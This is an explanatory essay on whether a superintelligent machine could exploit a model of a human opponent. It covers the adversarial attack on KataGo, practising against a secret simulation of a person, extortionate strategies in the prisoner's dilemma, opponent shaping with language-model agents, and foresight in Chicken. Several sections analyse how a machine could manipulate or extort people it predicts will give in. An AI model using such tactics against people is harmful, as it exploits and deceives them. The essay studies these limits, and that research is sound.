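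Each defence worked well against the attack it was designed for but failed against the next one. The attack on the May 2024 version needed only 293 processor-days of further training, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used by then, although it built on earlier attackers that had needed much more. The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. One fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The rounds also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, since the original version won 66% of games against it.

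Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that choose moves exactly as it does. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024. They also mention another team's program, which combines both types of network and handles rings better, but not perfectly.

### How much the knowledge was worth

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of Go is 0. KataGo would average 0 against a copy of itself. The attacker averaged about 0.95 against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. At 10 million visits it is still at least 0.44.

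A novice without this knowledge would lose almost every game to KataGo and so average about −1. Knowing the opponent therefore gained the attacker nearly 2 points a game, where 2 is the largest possible gain. Becoming as good at Go as KataGo would have gained it less.

However, training the attacker took as much computation as one graphics processor could do in about six years. KataGo had been public since 2019, and apparently none of the many enthusiasts and professionals who had used it had learned to exploit rings. The researchers added a systematic search for ways to beat it, and KataGo was an unusually convenient opponent to search against.

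### From a copied program to a simulated person

KataGo did not change during the attacker's training or their test games, so a trick that won once kept winning. A person who lost a ring in one game would look out for rings in the next. (Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could defend themselves similarly, by continuing to learn while under attack.) But people change much less within a single game, and a machine that has found a mistake in advance may need to exploit it only once.

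The researchers could also copy KataGo, run it on any position and play it a million times, which nobody can do with a person. At ten games a day, a human opponent would need about 277 years to play as many games as the attacker did.

A superintelligence could get round these limits by building a simulation of the person and practising against it. It could try the same position a thousand times, resetting the simulation after each loss so that it remembers nothing. The person would not know about the practice. A good enough simulation could also learn from its losses as the person does, which would let the machine find out how often a trick works before the person sees through it.

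Practising against a simulation helps only where the simulation makes the same mistakes as the real person. The attacker practised against KataGo itself, so any mistake it found was one KataGo really made. Chess models of individual players still predict about four moves in ten incorrectly.

The mistakes most worth exploiting may be the hardest for a model of the opponent to reproduce. As with the poker models, records of ordinary games leave gaps, and KataGo's trouble with rings hardly ever showed in its normal games. An imitation based on those games might still have misjudged rings, as other Go programs do, but only because it was built in a similar way. In positions that a person has never faced, a simulation of them has to rely on how people in general would react, so it no longer models the individual.

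Practice against a flawed simulation also turns up mistakes that only the simulation makes. An attack that won 97% of its games against KataGo won only about 6% against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, although both programs share KataGo's main weakness and are as similar to it as one could reasonably hope for. Even versions of the same program differ enough to affect an attack. After the attacker trained further against the May 2023 version of KataGo, its win rate against the original version fell from 97% to 56%.

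Suppose a machine finds a trick that always beats its simulation of a person, and there is a 30% chance that the real person makes the same mistake as the simulation. If the trick loses whenever the person avoids that mistake, as the ring attack usually does, the machine wins 30% of the time by using it. In an even game of Go, a superhuman machine would win far more often by playing normally. If it gave a professional a nine-stone handicap, it would have little to lose by trying the trick, as in chess at heavy odds.

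The machine could improve its chances by practising against many different simulations of the person and keeping only the tricks that beat most of them. Pelrine's results suggest that a trick exploiting a broad mistake, one that doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, can also work against other opponents. But a trick that beats many simulations of one person may well beat many other people too, in which case the machine didn't need to know much about that person.

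It is also unclear whether people have any weakness as large as KataGo's. They learn from many opponents, and from teachers who can explain a rule in words, so they may have fewer blind spots than a program that has only played itself. None of these experiments tested human players for such blind spots.

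## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: steering an opponent who learns

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, so both players can do well or both can do badly, depending on how they treat each other over many rounds. The machine may therefore gain more by changing how the human plays than by exploiting their mistakes.

In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

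| | Human cooperates | Human defects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cooperates | 3 each | Machine 0, human 5 |
| Machine defects | Machine 5, human 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, defecting always earns more: 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The same happens if both know how many rounds there are and reason backwards from the last one, as in the centipede game. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) notes that cooperation becomes feasible when players cannot tell how long the game will last, because each can reward or punish the other later.

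Winning can now mean scoring more than the opponent or scoring a lot. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Shulman (2012) points out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it never outscores its opponent in a match, yet usually comes top in tournaments because it collects 3 points a round from anyone willing to cooperate. By contrast, always defecting won the most matches but scored the fewest points in a tournament of about 20 strategies run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin.

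A strategy's score also depends heavily on its opponents. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

### Forcing an unequal split

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. They call one family of these strategies extortionate. Both players average 1 point per round if they always defect, and an extorter ensures that its own gain above 1 is a chosen multiple of the opponent's. Despite the name, an extorter makes no threats and uses only legal moves.

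To enforce a factor of 3, the extorter looks at the last round and cooperates with the following probabilities.

| Who cooperated in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent | 7/26 |
| Neither | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, a tool of matrix algebra, but simple counting gives the same result. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds with each outcome, in the order of the table. The extorter cooperates in a share a + b of the rounds. Its cooperation also follows from what happened one round earlier, at a rate of (11/13)a + (1/2)b + (7/26)c. Over a long game the two figures must agree, so

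a + b = (11/13)a + (1/2)b + (7/26)c, or 4a + 13b = 7c.

The extorter averages 3a + 5c + d and the opponent 3a + 5b + d. Since the four shares add up to 1, their gains above 1 are 2a − b + 4c and 2a + 4b − c. Then

(2a − b + 4c) − 3(2a + 4b − c) = 7c − 4a − 13b = 0,

which means that the extorter's gain is exactly three times the opponent's.

This argument holds however the opponent plays, so they cannot escape the relation by using a longer memory or changing their strategy often. They control only the size of both gains. If they always defect, both players end up with 1.

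If the opponent always cooperates, then in each round either both players cooperate or only the opponent does. The extorter switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26. In the long run it must switch equally often in each direction, so (2/13)a = (7/26)c, where a is the share of rounds in which both cooperate and c is the share in which only the opponent does. Since a + c = 1, a is 7/11 and c is 4/11. The opponent gets 3 when both cooperate and 0 otherwise, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 when both cooperate and 5 otherwise, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73.

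A greedier extorter can do better still if the opponent keeps cooperating. At a factor of 5, the extorter's best score is 3.94 and the opponent's is 1.59. As the factor grows, the extorter's best score approaches 13/3, about 4.33. But the opponent's falls towards 1, which they could get by always defecting, so they have hardly any reason to cooperate.

A player can also fix the opponent's long-run average score at any value from 1 to 3. For example, cooperating with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes holds that average at exactly 2, whatever the opponent does. The same counting argument proves that this works. However, Press and Dyson show that no player can fix their own score this way, so the extorter's score still depends on what the opponent does.

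### Predicting how someone will learn

In a single round, knowing the human's next move would not help the machine choose its own, because defecting scores higher whatever the human does. Extortion relies on predicting that, over many rounds, someone who tries to raise their own score will end up cooperating.

Suppose the human normally cooperates but considers defecting once. If the extorter is cooperating in that round, the human gains 2 points immediately. But the extorter's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 11/13 to 1/2, so the human loses an average of 2.45 points over the following rounds. If the extorter is defecting, the human gains 1 point and later loses an average of 1.91. Defecting therefore leaves the human worse off on average, by about 0.45 points in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

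The human can learn this without understanding the strategy, just by noticing over many rounds that they do better when they cooperate more. This may take a while, because the gain from defecting is immediate and certain, while the loss comes later and varies with the extorter's random choices.

Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with a factor of 5 playing against an opponent who repeatedly made small strategy changes that raised its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the opponent ended up giving the extorter its best possible score, but they did not prove that this always happens. They call such an opponent "evolutionary", in contrast to one with a theory of mind, who realises that the other player might change strategy in response.

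### When the opponent refuses

A human who sees what the extorter is doing can refuse to cooperate. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

Against an extortion factor of 3, a human who always defects scores 0.91 points a round less than one who always cooperates, and the machine scores 2.73 less. Defecting makes sense if it persuades the machine to play fairly. Mutual cooperation would give the human 3 points a round, 1.09 more than giving in, so five rounds of it make up for six rounds of defecting.

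Refusing extortion is useless to the human if the machine never responds to refusal. A human who correctly predicts that the machine will never relent does best to give in, so their foresight hurts them (the section on Chicken takes this up). Press and Dyson advise an extorter who faces an evolutionary opponent to leave the strategy running unattended. If the opponent might be able to reason about the extorter, they recommend watching for signs of refusal and perhaps lowering the extortion factor.

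People can also resist extortion without understanding it, because anyone who returns each defection punishes the extorter. Shulman notes that tit for tat ends up in constant mutual defection against an extorter. Once both players defect in the same round, neither strategy cooperates again.

If both players know about these strategies, they can use them to protect cooperation. Press describes a treaty for doing this in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge. Each player fixes the other's score at 3, and a player whose score drops may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither player gains by cheating, because the other player controls their score.

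### Two experiments with people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The researchers did not tell them how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

Two of the programs were extortionate and two were generous. A generous program cooperates after every round of mutual cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. As *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) explains, one formula covers both kinds:

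k − (program's score) = factor × (k − opponent's score).

Setting k to 1 makes the program extortionate, and setting it to 3 makes it generous. If a generous program uses a factor of 3 and its opponent averages less than 3 points a round, the program falls short of 3 points by three times as much as the opponent does. A generous program therefore never outscores its opponent in the long run. A factor of 1 makes the scores equal, as tit for tat does.

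The students played for euros, at ten cents a point. In points per round, the programs earned the following averages.

| Program | Factor | Program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Judging by the students' average earnings, they scored about 1.28 a round against strong extortion and about 2.80 against strong generosity.

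People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate opponents and 68% against generous ones, although cooperating paid about equally well against both. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortionate opponents never cooperated, and fewer than 14% always did. Among those facing generous opponents, one person in 30 never cooperated in those rounds, and more than 63% always did.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment. Against strong extortion, someone who cooperated ten percentage points less often lowered the program's score by about 0.29 points a round and their own by 0.11. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. But habit may also explain much of the result. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. This is close to tit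 for tat, which defeats extortion even when the player doesn't intend to punish it.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 256 students in China, using the strong versions of both programs. Some students played 60 rounds and others 500. The researchers told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Each combination of program, length and information had 32 students.

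| | Told it was a program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds | Extortion scored more, 2.94 against 2.26 | Generosity scored more |
| 60 rounds | No clear difference | Generosity scored more |

In the long game against a known program, people cooperated about equally often with the extorter (68%) and the generous program (65%), so the extorter's larger share gave it the higher score. People learned to cooperate with the extorter, and their cooperation rate rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds the extorter averaged 3.13, slightly more than it would have scored under mutual cooperation. Its opponents must have averaged only about 1.65 over the whole game, given the relation it enforces between the two players' scores.

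Both conditions seem to have been necessary. People need time to work out a strategy that chooses at random, and 60 rounds may not be enough. But the students who played 500 rounds without knowing that they faced a program became less cooperative with the extorter over time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. People who know that the machine follows a fixed program also have no practical reason to refuse to cooperate, since they can't change how it plays.

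A superintelligence would have trouble getting the same result. The human would know that they were playing a machine, but would have little reason to believe that it was following a fixed program. They could reasonably expect it to respond to a refusal. In a closed game, the machine cannot show them its code or make a promise, so it can prove that it won't give in only by continuing to lose points while they refuse.

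### Knowing who will give in

The extortionate programs had no information about the individuals they played. They relied on a prediction about people in general, which was wrong for many of the students who thought they might be playing a person. A model of each opponent would help in deciding whom to extort and how much to demand.

Suppose that fair play earns the machine 3 points a round in a long game, and that people respond to an extortion factor of 3 by either always cooperating or always defecting. Extortion then earns the machine an average of 41/11 points a round against those who cooperate and 1 against those who defect. If a share q of people cooperate, the overall average is (41/11)q + (1 − q), which is more than 3 only if q is above 11/15, or about 73%.

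If only half of people would give in, a machine with a population model should play fairly with everyone and score 3. A machine with a model of each individual could extort those who would give in and cooperate with the rest, averaging 3.36. If everyone would give in, the individual model would add nothing. In practice, fair play scores less than 3, since even the generous programs averaged under 2.4, so the share of people who must give in for extortion to beat fair play might be somewhat lower than these figures imply.

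The machine could instead try extortion for a while and fall back on fair play with anyone who resists. This would lose points during the trial, and a human who had seen the machine relent once would have good reason to resist the next time. The machine could avoid both problems if it knew in advance how someone would react, but neither experiment tested whether researchers could predict which students would give in.

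People also try to extort one another. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that they succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

Unequal power makes extortion easier. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) describes games in which one player could have a partner replaced. The 13 players who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while the 16 who did not extort earned 22.1. The machine cannot threaten replacement in the two-player game, so it would lack this extra means of pressure.

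### Shaping a learner

An extortion strategy stays the same throughout the game. A player could instead change its behaviour as the opponent learns, for example by rewarding cooperation at first and exploiting it later. This is an example of opponent shaping, which means choosing moves for their effect on what the opponent learns as well as for their immediate payoff.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this kind of steering with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. One copy, the learner, updated after every 20-round game to increase its score. The other, the shaper, updated only after each series of five games, based on its total score, so training rewarded it for moves that changed the learner's later behaviour to the shaper's advantage. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. Defecting against a cooperator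 scored 4 points in this version of the game instead of 5.

| Players | First player's average score | Second player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The learner ended up cooperating in nearly every round while the shaper defected. No extortion strategy could have achieved this against an opponent who plays a best response. Such an opponent gets at least 1 a round, because it can always defect, and with these payoffs that limits the extorter to 3.67. The shaper had trained the learner to do worse than it would have done by always defecting.

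During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. Perhaps the learner had by then nearly stopped defecting, and so rarely had a chance to discover that defecting would score higher. The extra information does not explain the result, because a learner that received a similar count of outcomes without the shaper's training still ended up at 1.00.

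Shaping worked in matching pennies too, where the learner picked up habits that the shaper could predict, and the shaper averaged 0.99 a round. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used shaping to benefit both players. When they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6, the shaper led the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The shaper averaged 5.88 and the learner averaged 2.86.

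The shaper adapted somewhat to each learner. It scored between 3.95 and 3.99 against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and it withdrew its own cooperation faster from the more cooperative ones. But it trained separately against each of them, over at least 20,000 rounds, much as the program that beat KataGo had trained against KataGo.

An opponent can be shaped even when it adapts only within a single game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies in games of 100 rounds. It learned to identify which kind of opponent it faced and adjust its play during the game. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adjust.

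When two agents that had learned extortion played each other and kept learning, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against each other, without the varied fixed strategies, or if they received a description of their opponent at the start and didn't need to work it out. In these experiments, the ability to adapt to an opponent made an agent exploitable, but it also helped two such agents cooperate.

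Neither team tested its agents against people, who do not update by a known rule after every 20 rounds. A person scoring 0.10 a round would probably try defecting and find that it guarantees at least 1. With the usual payoffs, someone who insists on averaging at least 1 a round limits the machine to an average of 13/3, however well it can predict their learning.

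## Chicken: when being predictable helps the human

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or drive straight. They choose once, at the same moment, so neither has time to learn about the other. The payoffs run from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

| | Human swerves | Human drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Machine swerves | 3 each | Machine 2, human 4 |
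| Machine drives straight | Machine 4, human 2 | 1 each |

Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither can predict the other, one Nash equilibrium is for both to swerve half the time. Swerving and driving straight then both average 2.5, so neither player gains by changing. In the other two equilibria, one player always drives straight and the other always swerves.

### The paradox of omniscience

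In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), Steven Brams used game theory to ask how a being with godlike powers would fare in games against a person, and found that knowing everything can be a handicap. Suppose the machine foresees the human's choice perfectly and the human knows this. If the human is going to swerve, the machine will drive straight, and the human will get 2. If the human is going to drive straight, the machine will swerve to avoid the crash, and the human will get 4. The human therefore drives straight, and the machine gets 2, half a point less than its average in the mixed equilibrium without foresight.

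Chicken is one of several such games. There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In his chapter on this problem, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams lists six in which the human gets their best outcome at the predictor's expense in this way. In two more, the human does better than the predictor, although both would prefer another outcome. The human avoids the move that could lead to it because the predictor, which always makes its best reply, would instead choose an outcome that is even better for itself and leaves the human worse off.

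Chicken already has an equilibrium in which the machine swerves, so foresight arguably only selects it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a game in which foresight does more than select an existing equilibrium.

| | Human plays left | Human plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays up | Machine 0, human 3 | Machine 1, human 2 |
| Machine plays down | Machine 2, human 1 | 0 each |

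Without prediction, left is better for the human whatever the machine does. The machine can work this out, so it plays down and gets 2. If the machine can foresee the human's move, the human can play right, knowing that the machine will reply with up. The human then gets 2 and the machine gets 1. When prediction is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone paid the machine to predict, so that it always did, only the second would remain.

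### What the human has to know

The paradox arises only if the human knows about the machine's foresight. Suppose the human thinks the opponent is an ordinary person and swerves half the time. The machine foresees each choice and does the opposite, so the two never crash and both average 3. With only a population model, in which people swerve half the time, the machine would average 2.5. Once people know that the machine foresees their choices and will adapt to them, they drive straight and the machine gets 2.

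The foresight doesn't have to be perfect. If the machine predicts correctly with probability q and acts on its prediction, the human averages 1 + 3q by driving straight and 3 − q by swerving. Driving straight is better whenever q is above 1/2. At 60% accuracy, the human averages 2.8 by driving straight and 2.4 by swerving. (The machine would average only 1.6 against a human who drives straight, so it would do better to ignore its predictions and always swerve.)

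The human doesn't have to announce anything either. In the film version of Chicken, a driver might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that swerving is no longer possible. Against a predictor, being about to drive straight has the same effect. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compares this to showing your move and leaving the room before the other player has chosen. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses the term "first mover rationality" for making a decision on the assumption that the other players will adapt to it.

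Being predictable helps the human only if they will actually drive straight. If they intend to but will lose their nerve, a good predictor will foresee the swerve, drive straight itself and get the payoff of 4. A detailed model of the individual could be valuable here, because it might distinguish people who will hold firm from people who only think they will.

### If the machine commits first

The paradox also assumes that the machine responds to its prediction. If the machine has bound itself to drive straight, and the human knows it, the human can only get 2 by swerving or 1 by driving straight. The human therefore swerves, and the machine gets 4. Then the human's foresight is the disadvantage, as it is for someone who knows that an extorter will never relent.

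As with extortion, though, the machine cannot prove its commitment in advance. A machine that secretly removed its own steering wheel would crash into anyone who still expected it to swerve. The human's choice therefore depends on the probability s they assign to such a commitment. Driving straight gets them 4 − 3s on average, while swerving gets them 2 whether or not the machine is committed, so they should drive straight as long as s is below 2/3.

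That threshold depends heavily on how bad a crash is. In Brams's payoffs, a crash scores only one point less than swerving while the other player drives on. If a crash scored −1,000 instead of 1, the human should swerve unless they thought the chance that the machine had bound itself was below about one in 500. Few people could be that sure about a superintelligence. In a game with real cars, even a small doubt might be enough to remove the human's advantage.

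Brams avoided the paradox by changing the rules. In his "theory of moves", the players can keep changing their choices in turn after the first one, and each looks ahead to where the changes will lead. A closed game doesn't allow this. Jordan's *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player makes a single choice. Brams also suggests regarding the loss as something the predictor accepts in exchange for knowing the future. In Chicken, though, this seems a poor exchange, because the information helps the machine only if the human doesn't know that the machine has it.

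### An agent that simulates its predictor

Decision theorists have run into the same difficulty while trying to define rational choice for machines. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

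The machine can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the machine, but knows it is a powerful predictor and expects it to adapt to whatever they write, so they write 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, because any larger number would get it nothing. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, the agent with better predictions "loses" to the "dumber" one.

The machine treats the 9 from its simulation as a settled fact and looks for the best reply. It doesn't take into account that the human wrote 9 only because they expected it to reply with 1. This result is more surprising because the machine follows updateless decision theory, which seems like the right remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes that theory as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do.

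An earlier version, by Gary Drescher, is based on Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one or both of two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. In Drescher's version, the predictor reasons about the agent in general terms, while the agent can simulate the predictor in detail. Once the agent has worked out whether the million is there, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more either way. The predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas one that reliably took only the second box would have got $1 million.

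Commenters in the LessWrong discussion also considered the ultimatum game with an all-knowing proposer. Suppose the responder has firmly decided to reject anything less than $9 out of $10. An ordinary proposer who offers $5 gets nothing, while the all-knowing one foresees the refusal, offers $9 and keeps $1. Foresight helps the proposer against this responder, but it also gives the responder a reason to demand so much, since an ordinary proposer would be unlikely to offer $9.

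Another commenter pointed out that a rock on the accelerator would win at Chicken against any intelligent opponent. Others objected that a rock can't win anything because it has no preferences. Either way, the example suggests that the human benefits because the machine can no longer change the human's move, not because the human lacks intelligence.

### Choosing a policy instead of a move

The machine could avoid the trap by deciding in advance how it will respond to each prediction, and then keeping to the decision even when it would be better off breaking it. The table shows what happens in Chicken if the human knows the machine's policy.

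| The machine's policy | Human's best move | Human's payoff | Machine's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the best reply to the predicted move | Drive straight | 4 | 2 |
| Always swerve | Drive straight | 4 | 2 |
| Copy the predicted move | Swerve | 3 | 3 |
| Always drive straight | Swerve | 2 | 4 |

The machine earns the most by always going straight, which requires no prediction, but it is harder to make people believe in this policy than in copying. If the human thinks the alternative is a machine that makes its best reply, they need to be more than two-thirds sure that the machine always goes straight before they swerve. They need to be only a little over half sure that it copies, because a copying machine also rewards them for swerving.

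*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a rule of this kind, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure, rather than which act, would lead to the best outcome. A machine following this rule might settle on always writing 5 in Slepnev's game. A human who knew that would do best to write 5 too.

This works only if the human has some idea of how the machine decides. A person who has never heard of the policy will write 9 anyway, and the machine then loses a dollar by keeping to it. The policy also doesn't help against someone who would write 9 whatever the machine did. The best reply to such a person is to write 1, a point made in the LessWrong discussion about a simple program that always makes the greedy choice. To tell the two kinds of people apart, the machine would need to identify why they chose 9 as well as predict that they will.

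But if the machine gives way to people who are truly stubborn, other people have a reason to become stubborn. One commenter observes that making yourself dumber to gain this advantage is as hard as any other way of committing yourself in advance. A machine that modeled people well enough might also notice that someone had become stubborn for this reason, and refuse to give way.

Over many rounds, the machine could build a reputation for refusing to swerve. Each time both players drive straight, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get by swerving. If the human eventually starts to swerve, the machine gets 4 instead of 2, so one such round makes up for two crashes. But the human faces the same payoffs and can hold out for the same reason. Knowing how many crashes this person will tolerate would help the machine decide whether to start.

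Randomising can reduce what the machine loses by refusing to swerve. Suppose the machine swerves whenever it predicts that the human will swerve, but drives straight with probability r when it predicts that the human will drive straight. The human then averages 4 − 3r by driving straight and gets 3 by swerving, so any r above 1/3 makes swerving better. If the human drives straight anyway, a machine with r just above 1/3 averages about 1.67, instead of the 1 it would get from a certain crash. If the crash were worse for the human, a smaller r would be enough. The policy works only if the human knows it and the machine follows it even when that means crashing.

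Randomising would be a mistake for the human. A coin toss protected them completely from prediction in matching pennies, but in Chicken it gives up the advantage of being predictable. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers predictors that face randomness they cannot foresee. If the human tosses a fair coin that the machine can't predict, the machine averages 2.5 whichever move it makes. The human averages 3.5 if the machine swerves and 1.5 if it drives straight, but could have had a certain 4 by driving straight.

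### When predictability helps both players

Being predictable can also help the human without hurting the machine. In a game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, Alice can entrust $100,000 of savings to an AI assistant from the company Bobble. If the assistant behaves honestly, she and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. If it cheats, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without prediction, Alice expects to be cheated and keeps her money in the bank.

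Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. In one equilibrium, she checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the assistant cheats 7% of the time. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The calculation is the same if the machine decides whether to trust and a human might cheat. An honest person then benefits from an opponent who can see that they are honest.

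### Why it cannot happen in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, the human can't gain from being predictable in this way. A best response to any strategy earns the machine at least v, the value of the game, so no commitment by the human can hold a well-informed machine below v. A machine that distrusts its information can ignore it and play an equilibrium strategy. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the predictor gets at least v even if predicting subtracts from its payoff, because it can choose not to predict.

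In one of the paper's examples, both players pick a whole number from 1 to N. The machine wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With ten numbers and no prediction, the game is worth −0.8 to the machine. With perfect prediction, the machine wins 1 every time. Committing to a number doesn't help the human the way committing to drive straight does in Chicken, because the machine would match it.

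Foresight doesn't lower what the machine can guarantee itself in Chicken either. Swerving guarantees it at least 2, even if it knows nothing about its opponent, and Brams's human never pushes it below that. The machine loses the extra half point it would have averaged in the mixed equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a human who plays an equilibrium strategy already holds the machine to v, so it has nothing above its guarantee to lose.

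Most humans let the machine average more than v, but a reputation for prediction can reduce that surplus. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with a blank move, any sound player wins 0.10 a round from someone who plays blank 10% of the time. If that person hears that a superintelligence has been studying them, they might choose more carefully and stop playing blank. The machine would then lose winnings it could have had without predicting anyone, but the human's extra care could not push the machine's average below zero, the value of that game.
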